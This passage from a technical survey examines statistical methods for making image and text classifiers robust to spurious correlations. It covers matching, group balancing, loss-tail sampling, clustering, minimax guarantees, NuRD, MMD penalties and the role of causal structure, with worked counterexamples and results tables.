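| Alternative model, first collection | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternative model, reversed collection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models fit both collections exactly, but in the alternative model all images have the same score. A red anchor of class 1 is therefore matched with a random class 0 image, which is green 80% of the time in the first collection. Matching leaves the spurious correlation as strong as it was. The theorem assumes a continuous Z, but reversing the sign of a normally distributed latent variable in class 1 alone gives a counterexample that meets all the theorem's conditions for n = k = 1.

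In *β-Intact-VAE*, Wu and Fukumizu (2021) face the same difficulty in estimating treatment effects, because their decoder receives the treatment. They identify the latent variable only up to a separate transformation for each treatment, and they add an explicit condition that these transformations are equal. In their experiments, recovery was better when the prior did not depend on the treatment. Wang and colleagues cannot remove the corresponding dependence, because p(Z | Y) is the correlation they are trying to measure.

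If each label needs nk + 1 environments of its own, the requirement becomes |E| > nk. Colored MNIST, VLCS and OfficeHome would then each allow one latent dimension, and DomainNet would allow two, regardless of the number of classes. The transformations for different labels would still have to agree.

In practice, one network decodes all the labels, which may encourage it to represent red the same way for each. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they encoded coloured digits and decoded the result with a different label. The digit's shape changed, but its colour and some features of the handwriting stayed the same. The theorem does not guarantee this result, so the check is worth repeating on any new dataset.

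### Leaked labels and lost signal

The encoder receives the label as well as the image, so it can encode the label in Z. Suppose the encoder adds 5 to the redness variable in class 1 only, and the decoder subtracts it. The penalty term does not increase, because the prior for class 1 can shift by the same amount. The means for classes 1 and 0 are now 6 and −1, and at the class 1 mean the odds of class 1 are about 44 billion to 1. Almost every score is then close to 0 or 1, and nearly all class 1 anchors have the same closest partner, the class 0 image with the highest score.

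Comparing the scores with the label frequencies would not reveal the leak, because images with a score near 1 do belong to class 1. It would not reveal the swapped colour codes either, because half of the images with a score of 0.5 are in class 1.

A different problem arises when Z contains features that define the class. The decoder has to reconstruct the whole image from Y and Z, and the only other source of variation in the model is random noise on the pixels. Anything visible that the label does not settle must therefore go into Z. In Colored MNIST, the label does not settle the digit's shape, so Z has to describe that too. (The randomly flipped labels also violate the assumption of an injective mechanism, because the same image can have either label.)

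Suppose Z records both colour and shape in the thousand images, where shape indicates the right class 75% of the time.

| | Class 1 | Class 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, shape typical of class 1 | 300 | 25 | 0.92 |
| Red, shape typical of class 0 | 100 | 75 | 0.57 |
| Green, shape typical of class 1 | 75 | 100 | 0.43 |
| Green, shape typical of class 0 | 25 | 300 | 0.08 |

Exact matching on this score makes the classes equal in every row. This removes the link between colour and class, but also the one between shape and class, so the best possible classifier is right only half the time. The assumptions allow this case, since they require only that Z not determine the label completely. Comparing environments could in principle separate the two features, because shape agrees with the label equally often in both training environments while colour does not. However, the score uses all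 of Z. Partial mixing of this kind may help explain why the full method falls well short of the 75% ceiling on Colored MNIST.

Everyday photographs present the opposite problem, because seven dimensions are too few to describe their background, lighting, pose and camera. Wang and colleagues blame this limit for their weak result on VLCS. They attribute their better results on OfficeHome and DomainNet to the large number of classes, which allows more dimensions. Extra classes would not help under the stricter count above, so the better results may have another cause.

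Even with 64 latent dimensions, a VAE has to reconstruct about 150,000 pixel values. Training favours features that change many pixels, such as the colour of a digit or the brightness of a background. The traces that a hospital leaves in an X-ray change the pixels very little, so the VAE may leave them out even if they predict the label well.

### Recorded groups

The most direct alternative is to pay people to record the nuisance. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) compares methods with and without such records. Retraining a network's last layer on data balanced by recorded groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 66.4% to 92.9%.

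Records help only with the nuisances that people recorded. To test this, Ghaznavi and colleagues combined an everyday photograph, which determines the label, with a small red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing. Both the type of small picture and its colour were correlated with the label, but the records covered only the type. When colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, balancing by type alone did much worse than balancing by both. A method that used no records did better than balancing by type alone.

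### Predictions of a standard model

Other methods infer the nuisance from the behaviour of a model trained in the standard way. They look for whatever the model relies on, which may or may not be spurious.

*Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) uses the model's predictions in place of the nuisance. It samples the data so that both labels are equally common within each predicted class, then trains a second network on this sample. In the thousand images, a standard model predicts class 1 for red and class 0 for green, so balancing within each predicted class is the same as balancing within each colour.

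The method needs only one training environment, but it assumes that the standard model has learned the nuisance. Any method that uses a single environment needs some assumption of this kind. Li and Xie propose a test that uses a second environment. If images with the same prediction have different label distributions in the two environments, the model's features are unreliable and balancing is appropriate. In Colored MNIST, 200 images from the environment with reversed colours were enough to show that the standard model's features were unreliable.

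When the assumption is wrong, the method removes the feature it should keep. If the standard model had learned shape, balancing within its predictions would make shape useless and leave colour as the best remaining clue. The Colored MNIST results are consistent with this. Each column shows the accuracy in one environment after training on the other two.

| Share of test images where colour disagrees with the label | 10% | 20% | 90% |
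|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Feature Matching Intervention | 27.0% | 47.5% | 57.9% |

In the first column, the training environments have opposite colour correlations that nearly cancel, so colour is a weak clue and the assumption is likely to fail. Li and Xie suggest that the method did badly there because sampling discards images, and they expect longer training to fix it. But having too few images would normally push accuracy towards 50%, and the method scored 27.0%. When the two training environments are pooled equally, colour disagrees with the label 55% of the time. A network that could not use shape would therefore learn the reversed colour rule, which is only 10% accurate in the test environment.

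### Tails of the loss

Ghaznavi and colleagues use the standard model's loss instead. A model that relies on background has a high loss on waterbirds over land and a low loss on waterbirds over water. They take equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images from each class and retrain the last layer on them.

The colour balance depends on how many images we take from each end of the loss ranking. Among the thousand images, class 1 has 400 red ones with low loss and 100 green ones with high loss. Taking 100 from each end gives 100 of each colour, but taking 250 from each end uses the whole class and restores the ratio of 4 to 1. To choose the number without records of the nuisance, Ghaznavi and colleagues use the standard model's predictions to divide other held-out data into artificial environments, then pick the number that gives the best accuracy in the worst environment.

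They also prove when balanced tails exist, assuming that the model's outputs for the common and rare groups of a class each follow a normal distribution. Balanced tails always exist if the rare group has the larger standard deviation. Otherwise, the two means must be far enough apart. For instance, if the standard deviations are 1 for the rare group and 1.5 for the common one, the means must be at least 1.6 apart when the rare group makes up 20% of the class, and at least 2.5 apart when it makes up 5%.

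The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA without records of the nuisance. It goes wrong if images have a high loss for another reason, such as blur or a wrong label, because retraining then gives these images extra weight. The artificial environments can also fail to differ enough in their share of the rare group. In datasets with spurious correlations, this share differed between them by 28.7 percentage points on average, but in the smaller class of CivilComments, a set of online comments, it differed by only 0.8 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore restrict the version without records to data with spurious correlations.

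### Clusters of samples

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare each example's internal features in a standard model with the average features of every class. An example that is closer to another class's average than to its own probably has an unusual nuisance value. This comparison splits each class into a common and a rare group. They then learn a transformation that moves all examples of a class towards the midpoint between the averages of its two groups, and retrain the classifier with equal numbers of examples from both groups.

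For two classes, they prove that the split is exact in a simple model if B² · (2ρ − 1) > 1, where ρ is the share of examples with the usual nuisance value and B is the strength of the nuisance in the features relative to the class signal. With ρ = 0.8, as in the red and green images, colour must be more than about 1.3 times as strong as shape. With ρ = 0.6, it must be more than about 2.2 times as strong.

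| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% to 72.6% | 47.2% to 47.4% |
| Tails of the loss | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Clusters of samples | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Recorded groups | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The clusters also helped on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%. The standard model had focused on medical devices in the images, and the corrected one focused on clinically relevant areas.

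To test the effect of wrong groups, Li and colleagues used random groups in the transformation step on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.6%, while worst-group accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.0%. A weak nuisance causes less damage, because if no example of a class is closer to another class's average than to its own, the method finds no rare group and leaves that class out when it learns the transformation.

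## When training on balanced data gives a classifier that generalises

Even if matching works perfectly and a network trained on the balanced distribution learns its label probabilities exactly, the network may do badly in a new environment. Wang and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee, but it requires more than independence between label and nuisance.

### The minimax theorem

The theorem measures a classifier q by its cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that q gives to the correct label:

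L^e(q) = −E[log q(Y | X)], averaged over environment e

A classifier that guesses, giving each of the m labels probability 1/m, has a loss of log m in every environment. For two classes, this is about 0.69 nats.

Each environment e has its own best classifier, p(Y | X, E=e). Theorem 2.4 compares these classifiers by their highest loss in any environment. The one whose highest loss is lowest is minimax optimal. According to the theorem, this is the best classifier for a balanced distribution, pᴮ(Y | X), provided that two conditions hold:

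- In the balanced distribution, Y ⊥ Z | X. Once the image is given, the nuisance must carry no further information about the label.
- The environments are diverse. If label and nuisance are correlated in an environment, its best classifier must do worse than guessing in some other environment.

The proof calculates the loss of pᴮ(Y | X) in an arbitrary environment e:

1. Separate out the loss of guessing, using pᴮ(Y) = 1/m. The loss is log m + E[log( pᴮ(Y) / pᴮ(Y | X) )].
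2. Write the average over Y, Z and X. The environment determines how often each pair of label and nuisance occurs, but the generating mechanism p(X | Y, Z) is the same everywhere.
3. Replace pᴮ(Y) with pᴮ(Y | Z). This step uses Y ⊥ Z.
4. Replace pᴮ(Y | X) with pᴮ(Y | X, Z). This step uses the stronger condition, Y ⊥ Z | X.
5. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is now pᴮ(X | Z) / p(X | Y, Z). The average of its logarithm is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

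The result is

L^e(pᴮ(Y | X)) = log m − E_e[ KL( p(X | Y, Z) ‖ pᴮ(X | Z) ) ]

The divergence measures how much the images of one label differ from the average image with the same nuisance. It is never negative, so the balanced classifier is at least as good as guessing in every environment. Under the diversity condition, every classifier trained in a correlated environment is worse than guessing in at least one environment, so its highest loss across environments is greater than the balanced classifier's.

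In the remaining environments, label and nuisance are already independent. The proof uses Y ⊥ Z and Y ⊥ Z | X again to show that pᴮ(Y | X) is the best classifier there too. This step also assumes that the labels in these environments are equally common.

The red and green images satisfy Y ⊥ Z | X because the colour is visible in the image. Shape predicts the class correctly 75% of the time, so the divergence is 0.13 nats and the balanced classifier has a loss of 0.69 − 0.13 = 0.56 in every environment. The best classifier for the first collection has a loss of 0.42 on that collection and 1.06 on the reversed one.

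### How demanding the diversity condition is

The condition is hard to satisfy because it covers weak correlations as well as strong ones. Suppose colour agrees with the label 53% of the time in some environment. The best classifier for that environment relies on colour only slightly, so it still does better than guessing, with a loss of 0.61, even where colour always points to the wrong class. In this example, the condition fails for every environment in which colour agrees with the label between about 42% and 58% of the time, except at exactly 50%.

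Excluding such environments from the family conflicts with another part of the setup, which counts any mixture of environments as an environment. For example, a mixture of 55% from the first collection and 45% from the reversed one has an agreement of exactly 53%.

Puli and colleagues, who had proved a similar theorem a year earlier, give a family in which the condition does hold. Y is a normally distributed number with variance 1, and Z equals aY plus noise, where a can be any real number and identifies the environment. The input consists of noisy copies of Y and Z. A predictor trained at a = 0.1 relies very little on Z, but by their formula it is worse than guessing, which for a continuous label means predicting its overall distribution, once a falls below about −5.4. Unlike a colour, the nuisance Z can be arbitrarily large, so even slight reliance on it makes a predictor worse than guessing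 in some environments.

The balanced classifier can be minimax optimal without the condition. The balanced distribution is one of the environments, so for any classifier q,

max_e L^e(q) ≥ Lᴮ(q) ≥ Lᴮ(pᴮ(Y | X))

If the balanced classifier has the same loss in every environment, the right-hand side is also its highest loss, and no classifier can have a lower highest loss. This argument applies to the red and green images, where the loss is 0.56 in every environment. Its conclusion is stronger than the theorem's, which covers only the best classifiers for the environments in the family.

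### Unequal label frequencies

The last step of the proof covers only environments where the labels are equally common, but Wang and colleagues let label frequencies vary between environments. This gap can make the conclusion false. Suppose a mark appears on half of the images of class 1 and on none of class 0, regardless of colour, and the images contain no other clue to the class. If the mark is missing, the balanced classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1/3. Its average loss is 0.55 on images of class 1 and 0.41 on images of class 0. Its loss is therefore close to 0.55 in an environment where almost all images are of class 1.

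Suppose colour and class are also independent in another environment, but 55.3% of its images belong to class 1. The best classifier for this environment gives class 1 a probability of 0.38 when the mark is missing. It has a loss of 0.48 on both classes, and therefore in every environment, which is lower than the balanced classifier's worst-case loss. Adding two environments with strong and opposite colour correlations satisfies the diversity condition without changing this result.

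The theorem of Puli and colleagues does not have this gap because it assumes fixed label frequencies. If a new environment has different but known frequencies, they first weight the training data by the ratio of new to old frequencies. Label frequencies can matter more than the nuisance. If 90% of the red and green images in a new environment belong to class 1, giving class 1 a probability of 0.9 for every image results in a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.56 for the balanced classifier.

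Qiang and colleagues restated the theorem in 2025 for self-supervised learning, without including a diversity condition in the statement or requiring uniform labels. They conclude that a model is minimax optimal if it minimises the loss in every environment where label and nuisance are independent. Such a model may not exist. In the example with the mark, environments with 50% and 55.3% of class 1 have different best classifiers, although label and nuisance are independent in both.

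### A sum of two coins

The other condition, Y ⊥ Z | X, does not follow from balancing. Let Y be a fair coin, let Z equal 1 with probability 0.9 independently of Y, and let the input be X = Y + Z. The labels are equally common and Y ⊥ Z, so this distribution is balanced.

If X is 0 or 2, it determines both coins. If X is 1, then either Y = 0 and Z = 1, which has probability 0.45, or Y = 1 and Z = 0, which has probability 0.05. The best classifier therefore gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.1 when X is 1. But X and Z together determine Y, so Y and Z are dependent given X.

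The table shows how this classifier does in three environments. The last column is for a classifier trained on a different balanced distribution, in which Z is also a fair coin.

| Environment | Accuracy | Loss | Loss after training with a fair Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 with probability 0.9, independent of Y | 95% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Z = 1 with probability 0.1, independent of Y | 55% | 1.04 | 0.35 |
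| Z almost always equal to 1 − Y | 50% | 1.20 | 0.69 |

The classifier does worse than guessing in the second environment, which is also balanced and differs only in the frequency of Z. When Y ⊥ Z | X holds, the nuisance frequencies in the balanced data do not affect the best classifier. Here they do affect it, and full matching would leave them as uneven as they are in the training data.

A fair Z prevents the failure in this example. When X is 1, the classifier gives each label a probability of one half, and its loss never exceeds that of guessing. This works because the sum is symmetric, even though Y and Z remain dependent given X.

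The failure occurs at step 4 of the proof. Without Y ⊥ Z | X, the loss has an additional term,

E_e[ log( pᴮ(Y | X, Z) / pᴮ(Y | X) ) ]

In the third environment, the other terms cancel (0.69 − 0.69 = 0), so this term accounts for the entire loss of 1.20.

### Invertible inputs with noise

Wang and colleagues require an injective mechanism, but the sum is not injective because X = 1 can arise in two ways. Adding the difference Y − Z as a second input fixes this, since the sum and the difference together determine both coins. But the mechanism also adds noise. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 3, the difference provides little information, and the classifier again relies mostly on the sum. Its loss in the third environment is then about 1.12, still well above the loss from guessing. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss is close to zero.

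Puli and colleagues prove the same for continuous variables. Y and Z are related as in their earlier family, but the inputs are noisy versions of Y − Z and Y + Z. The predictor trained on balanced data (a = 0) does worse than guessing in infinitely many environments, including a = −3 and a = 6. On balanced data, Y tends to be high when Y + Z is high. At a = −3, Y + Z is about −2Y, so Y tends to be low when Y + Z is high.

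Wang and colleagues try to rule out such cases by assuming that Y and Z can each be recovered from X by removing a noise variable, and that the two noise variables are independent. They say this implies Y ⊥ Z | X, but as stated it does not. If X is the sum of two independent coin flips, Y and Z, then subtracting Z from X recovers Y, and subtracting Y recovers Z. Each coin is the other's noise variable, so the assumption holds, but Y and Z are dependent given X. The proof needs the noise variables to be independent given X.

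Y ⊥ Z | X holds in several common situations. It holds if the image shows the nuisance clearly, as with colour, or leaves no doubt about the label. It also holds if the label and the nuisance affect separate parts of the image, with independent noise in each part. It is most likely to fail when one feature reflects both and the image is too noisy to separate them, as may happen when a scanner changes the brightness of the same lung tissue that shows pneumonia. Schrouff and colleagues list this dependence among the known failures of balancing and reproduce it with digits whose colour depends on both label and nuisance.

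### Searching for a safe representation

Puli and colleagues developed a method for such cases, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD). It first approximates a balanced distribution, then trains a network on a representation r(X), a summary of the input, chosen so that under this distribution

Y ⊥ Z | r(X)

In the example with continuous variables, the sum of the two inputs is such a representation. The nuisance Z cancels out of (Y − Z) + (Y + Z), leaving 2Y plus noise.

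The minimax proof also works with r(X) in place of X, so a classifier that uses only r(X) is never worse than guessing. A constant satisfies the condition too but predicts nothing, so the method selects the most informative representation that satisfies it. Suppose some representation r* satisfies the condition, and no other representation that satisfies it adds information about the label once r* and Z are given. Puli and colleagues prove that r* is then the best of these representations in every environment, and that any other that is equally informative about the label on balanced data does just as well. Their example is a photograph with the background removed.

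The condition can discard too much information. In the sum of two coins, Y and Z remain dependent whether we merge any two values of X or none, so only a constant function of X satisfies the condition. The method would then do no better than guessing, whereas a classifier trained with a fair Z has 75% accuracy in the first two environments, and its loss never exceeds 0.69.

In practice, NuRD works in two steps:

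1. It applies the joint balancing weights, which it estimates with a model that predicts the label from the nuisance. A flexible model can memorise its training examples and give every correct label a probability of 1, which would leave the correlation in place. NuRD therefore divides the data into parts and calculates the weights for each part with a model trained on the others.
2. It trains the classifier on the weighted data, with a penalty on the mutual information between Z and the pair (Y, r(X)). A second network estimates this information during training.

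The penalty requires the label and representation to be jointly independent of the nuisance, which is a stricter condition than the theory needs. This keeps training from settling on a representation that describes only the nuisance, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a clue to the label is right 90% of the time when Z is negative and 50% of the time otherwise, and the input also shows the sign of Z. A classifier that uses the sign to decide when to rely on the clue reaches 70% accuracy on balanced data. The stricter condition rules out any use of the clue, so accuracy falls to 50%.

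The experiments covered four tasks, each with two equally common classes. In the three image tasks, the nuisance matched the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the new environment.

| Accuracy | Standard training: familiar data | Standard training: new environment | NuRD: familiar data | NuRD: new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated numbers | 84% | 39% | 71% | 58% |
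| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

On the digits, NuRD reached the highest accuracy possible without using colour. On the birds, it closed most of the gap to the 90% accuracy of a network trained on data with no correlation between bird and background. It used a strip of pixels around the edge of each image as the nuisance, so it did not need a description of each background. The X-rays came from two collections, one of which supplied most of the pneumonia cases in training. NuRD again used the edge of the image, this time as a proxy for unrecorded differences between scanners and hospitals. Puli and colleagues consider the accuracy on the X-rays too low for clinical use.

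The experiments compared NuRD only with standard training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from the penalty. A version that replaced the weights with images from a generator was less accurate on the digits (68%) and X-rays (41%), and did no better than chance on the birds. *Nuisances via Negativa*, which also uses the weighting version, warns that methods based on statistical constraints can be difficult to optimise and may still generalise poorly.

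### What a penalty adds to weighting

Makar and colleagues combined weights and a penalty at about the same time, but for images that do not mix label and nuisance. They assume that the label affects the image only through a part of it, X*, such as the bird. They also assume that the nuisance does not affect X* and that the full image determines X*. Y ⊥ Z | X then holds in the balanced distribution. The best classifier for that distribution uses only X*, and its loss is the same in every environment because label frequencies are fixed. It is therefore minimax optimal by the short argument above, without a diversity condition.

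Weighting alone would be enough to find this classifier with unlimited data, and the penalty is meant to help when data is limited. It compares the network's internal representations of images with Z = 0 and Z = 1 using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' average values that any function from a chosen class can produce. If the class is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the representations have the same distribution in both groups.

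The penalty has two benefits in theory. The first is that it limits how much the loss can increase in new environments. If the representation determines the label, the MMD on balanced data is at most τ, and the class of functions meets a technical condition, then the loss in any environment exceeds the loss on balanced data by less than 2τ.

The second benefit is that the network needs less data, because the penalty rules out many classifiers that use the nuisance but not the best one. Makar and colleagues show this for linear models with a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Let B_Z be the largest variation of the inputs along the direction in which their average changes with the nuisance, and B_R the largest variation in the remaining directions. For n examples, the bound is proportional to

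√(B_R² + B_Z²) / √n without the penalty, and B_R / √n with an MMD of zero

If B_Z is three times B_R, as it might be when the background fills most of the picture, the penalty reduces the bound by a factor of 3.2. Without the penalty, the same reduction would take ten times as much data. These are upper bounds, so the actual benefit may be different.

Applying the penalty without the weights reduces accuracy. If most birds over water are waterbirds, an accurate classifier's predictions must differ, on average, between water and land, so penalising that difference forces mistakes. Balancing removes the conflict between the penalty and accuracy because the two backgrounds then have the same mix of birds.

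Makar and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, selecting training images so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test, half of each sex had pneumonia. The scores are AUROCs averaged over five runs. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random pneumonia image above a random healthy one.

| | Same correlation as in training | No correlation |
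|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Weighting raised the score in the shifted test by 0.07, and the penalty added another 0.06 while barely lowering the score on familiar data. The score for standard training had a standard error of 0.066 across runs, so the gain from weighting is less certain than the gain from the penalty. On bird photographs, the penalty helped even when the training data had no correlation between bird and background, as the theory about limited data predicts.

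The penalty can overfit, because a network can make the two groups look alike on its training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore measure the MMD again on held-out data, reject models for which it differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest. This check requires the nuisance variable to be recorded, and their version handles only a single binary one.

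## How the causal structure of the task decides the outcome

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the label and a single nuisance both cause the input. This assumption fits photographs of animals but not helpfulness ratings of reviews, and it is incomplete for X-rays affected by two nuisances if the hospital recorded only one. Schrouff and colleagues worked out what joint balancing does under four causal graphs and tested it on each.

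### Three parts of the input

They divide the input X by its causal links:

- The label part, X*, has a link with Y but none with Z. In a wildlife photograph, this is the animal.
- The nuisance part, X_N, has a link with Z but none with Y. This is the landscape.
- The entangled part, X_M, has links with both. An example is the colour of a bear's fur if it depends on both the species and the surroundings.

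The links can run in either direction, so X* may be a cause or an effect of the label. A developer usually sees only the whole image and cannot access its parts directly.

The goal is a "risk-invariant" predictor, whose average loss is the same in every environment. The environments share the generating mechanism and the label frequencies, and only p(Z|Y) varies. Let f(X) be the best predictor for the jointly balanced data. Proposition 4.2 states that f is risk-invariant and optimal if two conditions hold in those data:

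X* ⊥ Z | Y and E[Y | X] = E[Y | X*]

The label part X* must not vary with the nuisance Z among examples with the same label, and the rest of the input must add no information about the label once X* is known. If X* is independent of Z given Y, changing p(Z|Y) does not change the joint distribution of X* and Y. The predictor f uses only X*, so its loss cannot change either.

The published proof ends with the claim that f has the lowest possible loss in every environment, which is too strong. The thousand red and green images meet both conditions, but in the first collection the balanced classifier has a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for one that also uses colour. It does follow that f is the best of the predictors that use only X*. It is also minimax optimal, by the short argument in the previous section.

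Corollary 4.3 gives conditions on the original data, which a developer who knows the graph can check before balancing:

(X_N, X_M) ⊥ (Y, X*) | Z and X* ⊥ Z | Y

The conditions that guarantee balancing will work require that, once the nuisance is known, the nuisance part and the entangled part carry no further information about the label or the label part. Tasks in which the label causes the input usually meet these conditions if the link between label and nuisance is purely spurious. Most tasks in which the input causes the label do not. Balancing may still work when the conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary.

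### Four tests

Each test adds an artificial nuisance to real data. The last two columns give results on data where the nuisance is unrelated to the label.

| Test | Accuracy on the model's own training distribution | Accuracy on uncorrelated data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes image, no balancing | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Label causes image, joint balancing | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
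| Text causes label, class balancing | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Text causes label, joint balancing | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Second nuisance, joint balancing | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Entangled colour, joint balancing | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

(The paper's appendix defines a group by its nuisance value alone. But two halves of a dataset cannot average 71.7% if one of them scores 38.0%, so the figures must refer to combinations of label and nuisance.)

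The task in the digit test is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, with 2% of the labels wrong. Coloured noise covers the top of each image. It is red for 95% of the digits below 5 and 10% of the rest, so colour alone predicts the label about 92% of the time. Balancing worked here, as the corollary predicts. A simple classifier could identify the colour from the unbalanced network's internal features 99.6% of the time, but it did no better than chance with the balanced network's features.

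The second task is to predict from the text of an Amazon clothing review whether readers found it helpful. Schrouff and colleagues added one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" and "my", and made the ending correlate with the rating. Joint balancing made the model more robust, but performance fell from 65.8% with class balancing to 57.4%, which they consider a large loss. Part of that gap comes from the spurious clue, because class balancing leaves the link between ending and rating in place and the model uses it. When both models are tested on the same reviews without the correlation, joint balancing does slightly better. An experiment with penalties, described below, gives better evidence of a real loss in performance.

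The third test uses the digits again, with a green cross added in the top left or top right corner. The cross appears in the same corner for 20% of the small digits and 90% of the large ones. Schrouff and colleagues balanced label and noise colour but not the cross. Balancing weakened the correlation between cross and colour from −0.60 to −0.16, but the network still relied on the cross and lost accuracy when the cross's position became uninformative. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes the same risk in hospitals, where a model may rely on another shortcut after developers have dealt with the first.

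In the last test, the colour of the noise follows OR(Y,Z), so it is red only when both label and nuisance are 0. This represents the failure that Puli and colleagues identified, in which label and nuisance remain dependent given the input. However, the worst-group accuracy of 0.0% overstates this failure because the test changes the generating mechanism as well as the correlation. In the test data, colour follows Z alone, so a quarter of the images are large digits with red noise, a combination that the training mechanism never produces. A network that has learned that red means a small digit gets all of these wrong, but its accuracy on the other three quarters is about 90%, almost the same as in training.

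Entanglement can break risk-invariance even when the mechanism is stable, as the sum of two coins showed. The paper's appendix has a similar example, in which Y and Z are independent fair coins and the classifier sees only OR(Y,Z). A classifier that picks the more probable label under this balanced distribution is right 75% of the time on balanced data, but 100% of the time if Z always equals Y and 50% if Z never equals Y.

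### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

In all four graphs, an unobserved common cause U links the label to the nuisance. For the digits with coloured noise, balancing produces the data that would arise if U no longer influenced the label and the nuisance, as if an arrow had been deleted from the graph. Proposition 5.1 states that this need not hold in general, and the reviews example illustrates why.

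Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are detailed and half are thin. Half of each kind go to generous readers and half to strict ones. Generous readers find 90% of detailed reviews and 50% of thin ones helpful, while strict readers find 50% of detailed reviews and 10% of thin ones helpful. The reviews for generous readers happen to use American spelling, and those for strict readers British spelling. Spelling is the nuisance Z, the readers' standards are U, and the level of detail is X*.

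| | American spelling | British spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, rated helpful | 225 | 125 |
| Detailed, rated unhelpful | 25 | 125 |
| Thin, rated helpful | 125 | 25 |
| Thin, rated unhelpful | 125 | 225 |
| Share of detailed reviews before balancing | 50% | 50% |
| Share of detailed reviews after balancing | 40% | 60% |

Before balancing, detail and spelling are independent. Balancing makes the two ratings equally common for each spelling, and in doing so it creates a dependence between them. In general,

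pᴮ(X* | Z) = Σ_y p(X* | Y=y, Z) · p(Y=y)

The rating is a "collider", a variable influenced by two others, and fixing the value of a collider makes its causes dependent. Among reviews found helpful, 83% of those read by strict readers are detailed (125 of 150), compared with 64% of those read by generous readers (225 of 350). For American spelling, the formula averages 64% and 17%, which gives 40%.

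The best predictor for the balanced reviews therefore still uses spelling. It gives a detailed review a 79% chance of being helpful if the spelling is American and 70% if it is British, whereas detail alone gives 70% in the original data. Spelling and rating are independent after balancing, but X* no longer contains all the information in the input about the rating.

The example also violates the method's basic assumption that p(X|Y,Z) is the same everywhere. If spelling were no longer correlated with the readers' standards, the share of detailed reviews among helpful ones with American spelling would rise from 64% to 70%, even though nobody had changed how they write or rate reviews. This doesn't happen in the digit tasks, because the label and the nuisance produce the image directly.

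Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation. After balancing, they detected no dependence between the label and the nuisance in a statistical test (p = 0.34), but a clear dependence between the useful input and the nuisance (p < 0.0001). Their appendix includes an example in which the label causes the input, but it does not support the proposition, because the balanced distribution does match the graph without the arrow.

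Colliders can also distort dataset audits. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) measures how easily a model can detect an attribute, such as a patient's sex, from the input. It compares examples with the same label only when the label causes the input, because otherwise the comparison could create a false association between input and attribute.

### When a penalty helps and when it interferes

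If a balanced model still relies on the nuisance, a developer might add a penalty to the training loss. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) showed that the right penalty depends on the direction of the causal link between input and label. If the label causes the input, predictions should be independent of the nuisance within each label, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If the input causes the label, predictions should be independent of the nuisance overall, f(X) ⊥ Z. Schrouff and colleagues applied each penalty to their balanced data, measuring dependence with the MMD, as Makar and colleagues did.

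| Test | Penalty | Result on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes image | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Little change |
| Second nuisance | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Worst-group accuracy falls to chance level |
| Entangled colour | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Worst-group accuracy improves markedly |
| Text causes label | f(X) ⊥ Z | Less robust than with the penalty alone |

The penalty fixes the entangled case because X* is still independent of Z within each label, so the network can satisfy the penalty by using X* and ignoring the colour. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that, with a second nuisance, the penalty pushes the network to rely on the cross alone. Balancing without a penalty does better in that case but does not solve the problem.

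For the reviews, the collider explains why balancing clashes with the penalty. In the original data, detail and spelling are independent, so a predictor can use all the detail and still satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z. After balancing, detail is correlated with British spelling, so the same penalty forces the predictor to discard some of the detail. In the Amazon test, a medium or strong penalty on the original data made accuracy nearly constant across environments. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, and accuracy was lower overall at the same penalty strength. Makar and colleagues found the opposite for X-rays. In their graph the label causes the image, and balancing removed the conflict between penalty and accuracy.

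The advice that follows is to use the penalty without balancing when the input causes the label. It requires knowing the graph, which developers often do not. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn it from data. They consider three structures, each with its own independence condition on the network's representation r(X):

- r(X) ⊥ E | Y if the label causes the input
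- Y ⊥ E | r(X) if the input causes the label and a hidden variable influences the input
- r(X) ⊥ E if a hidden variable influences the label and also affects part of the input by another route

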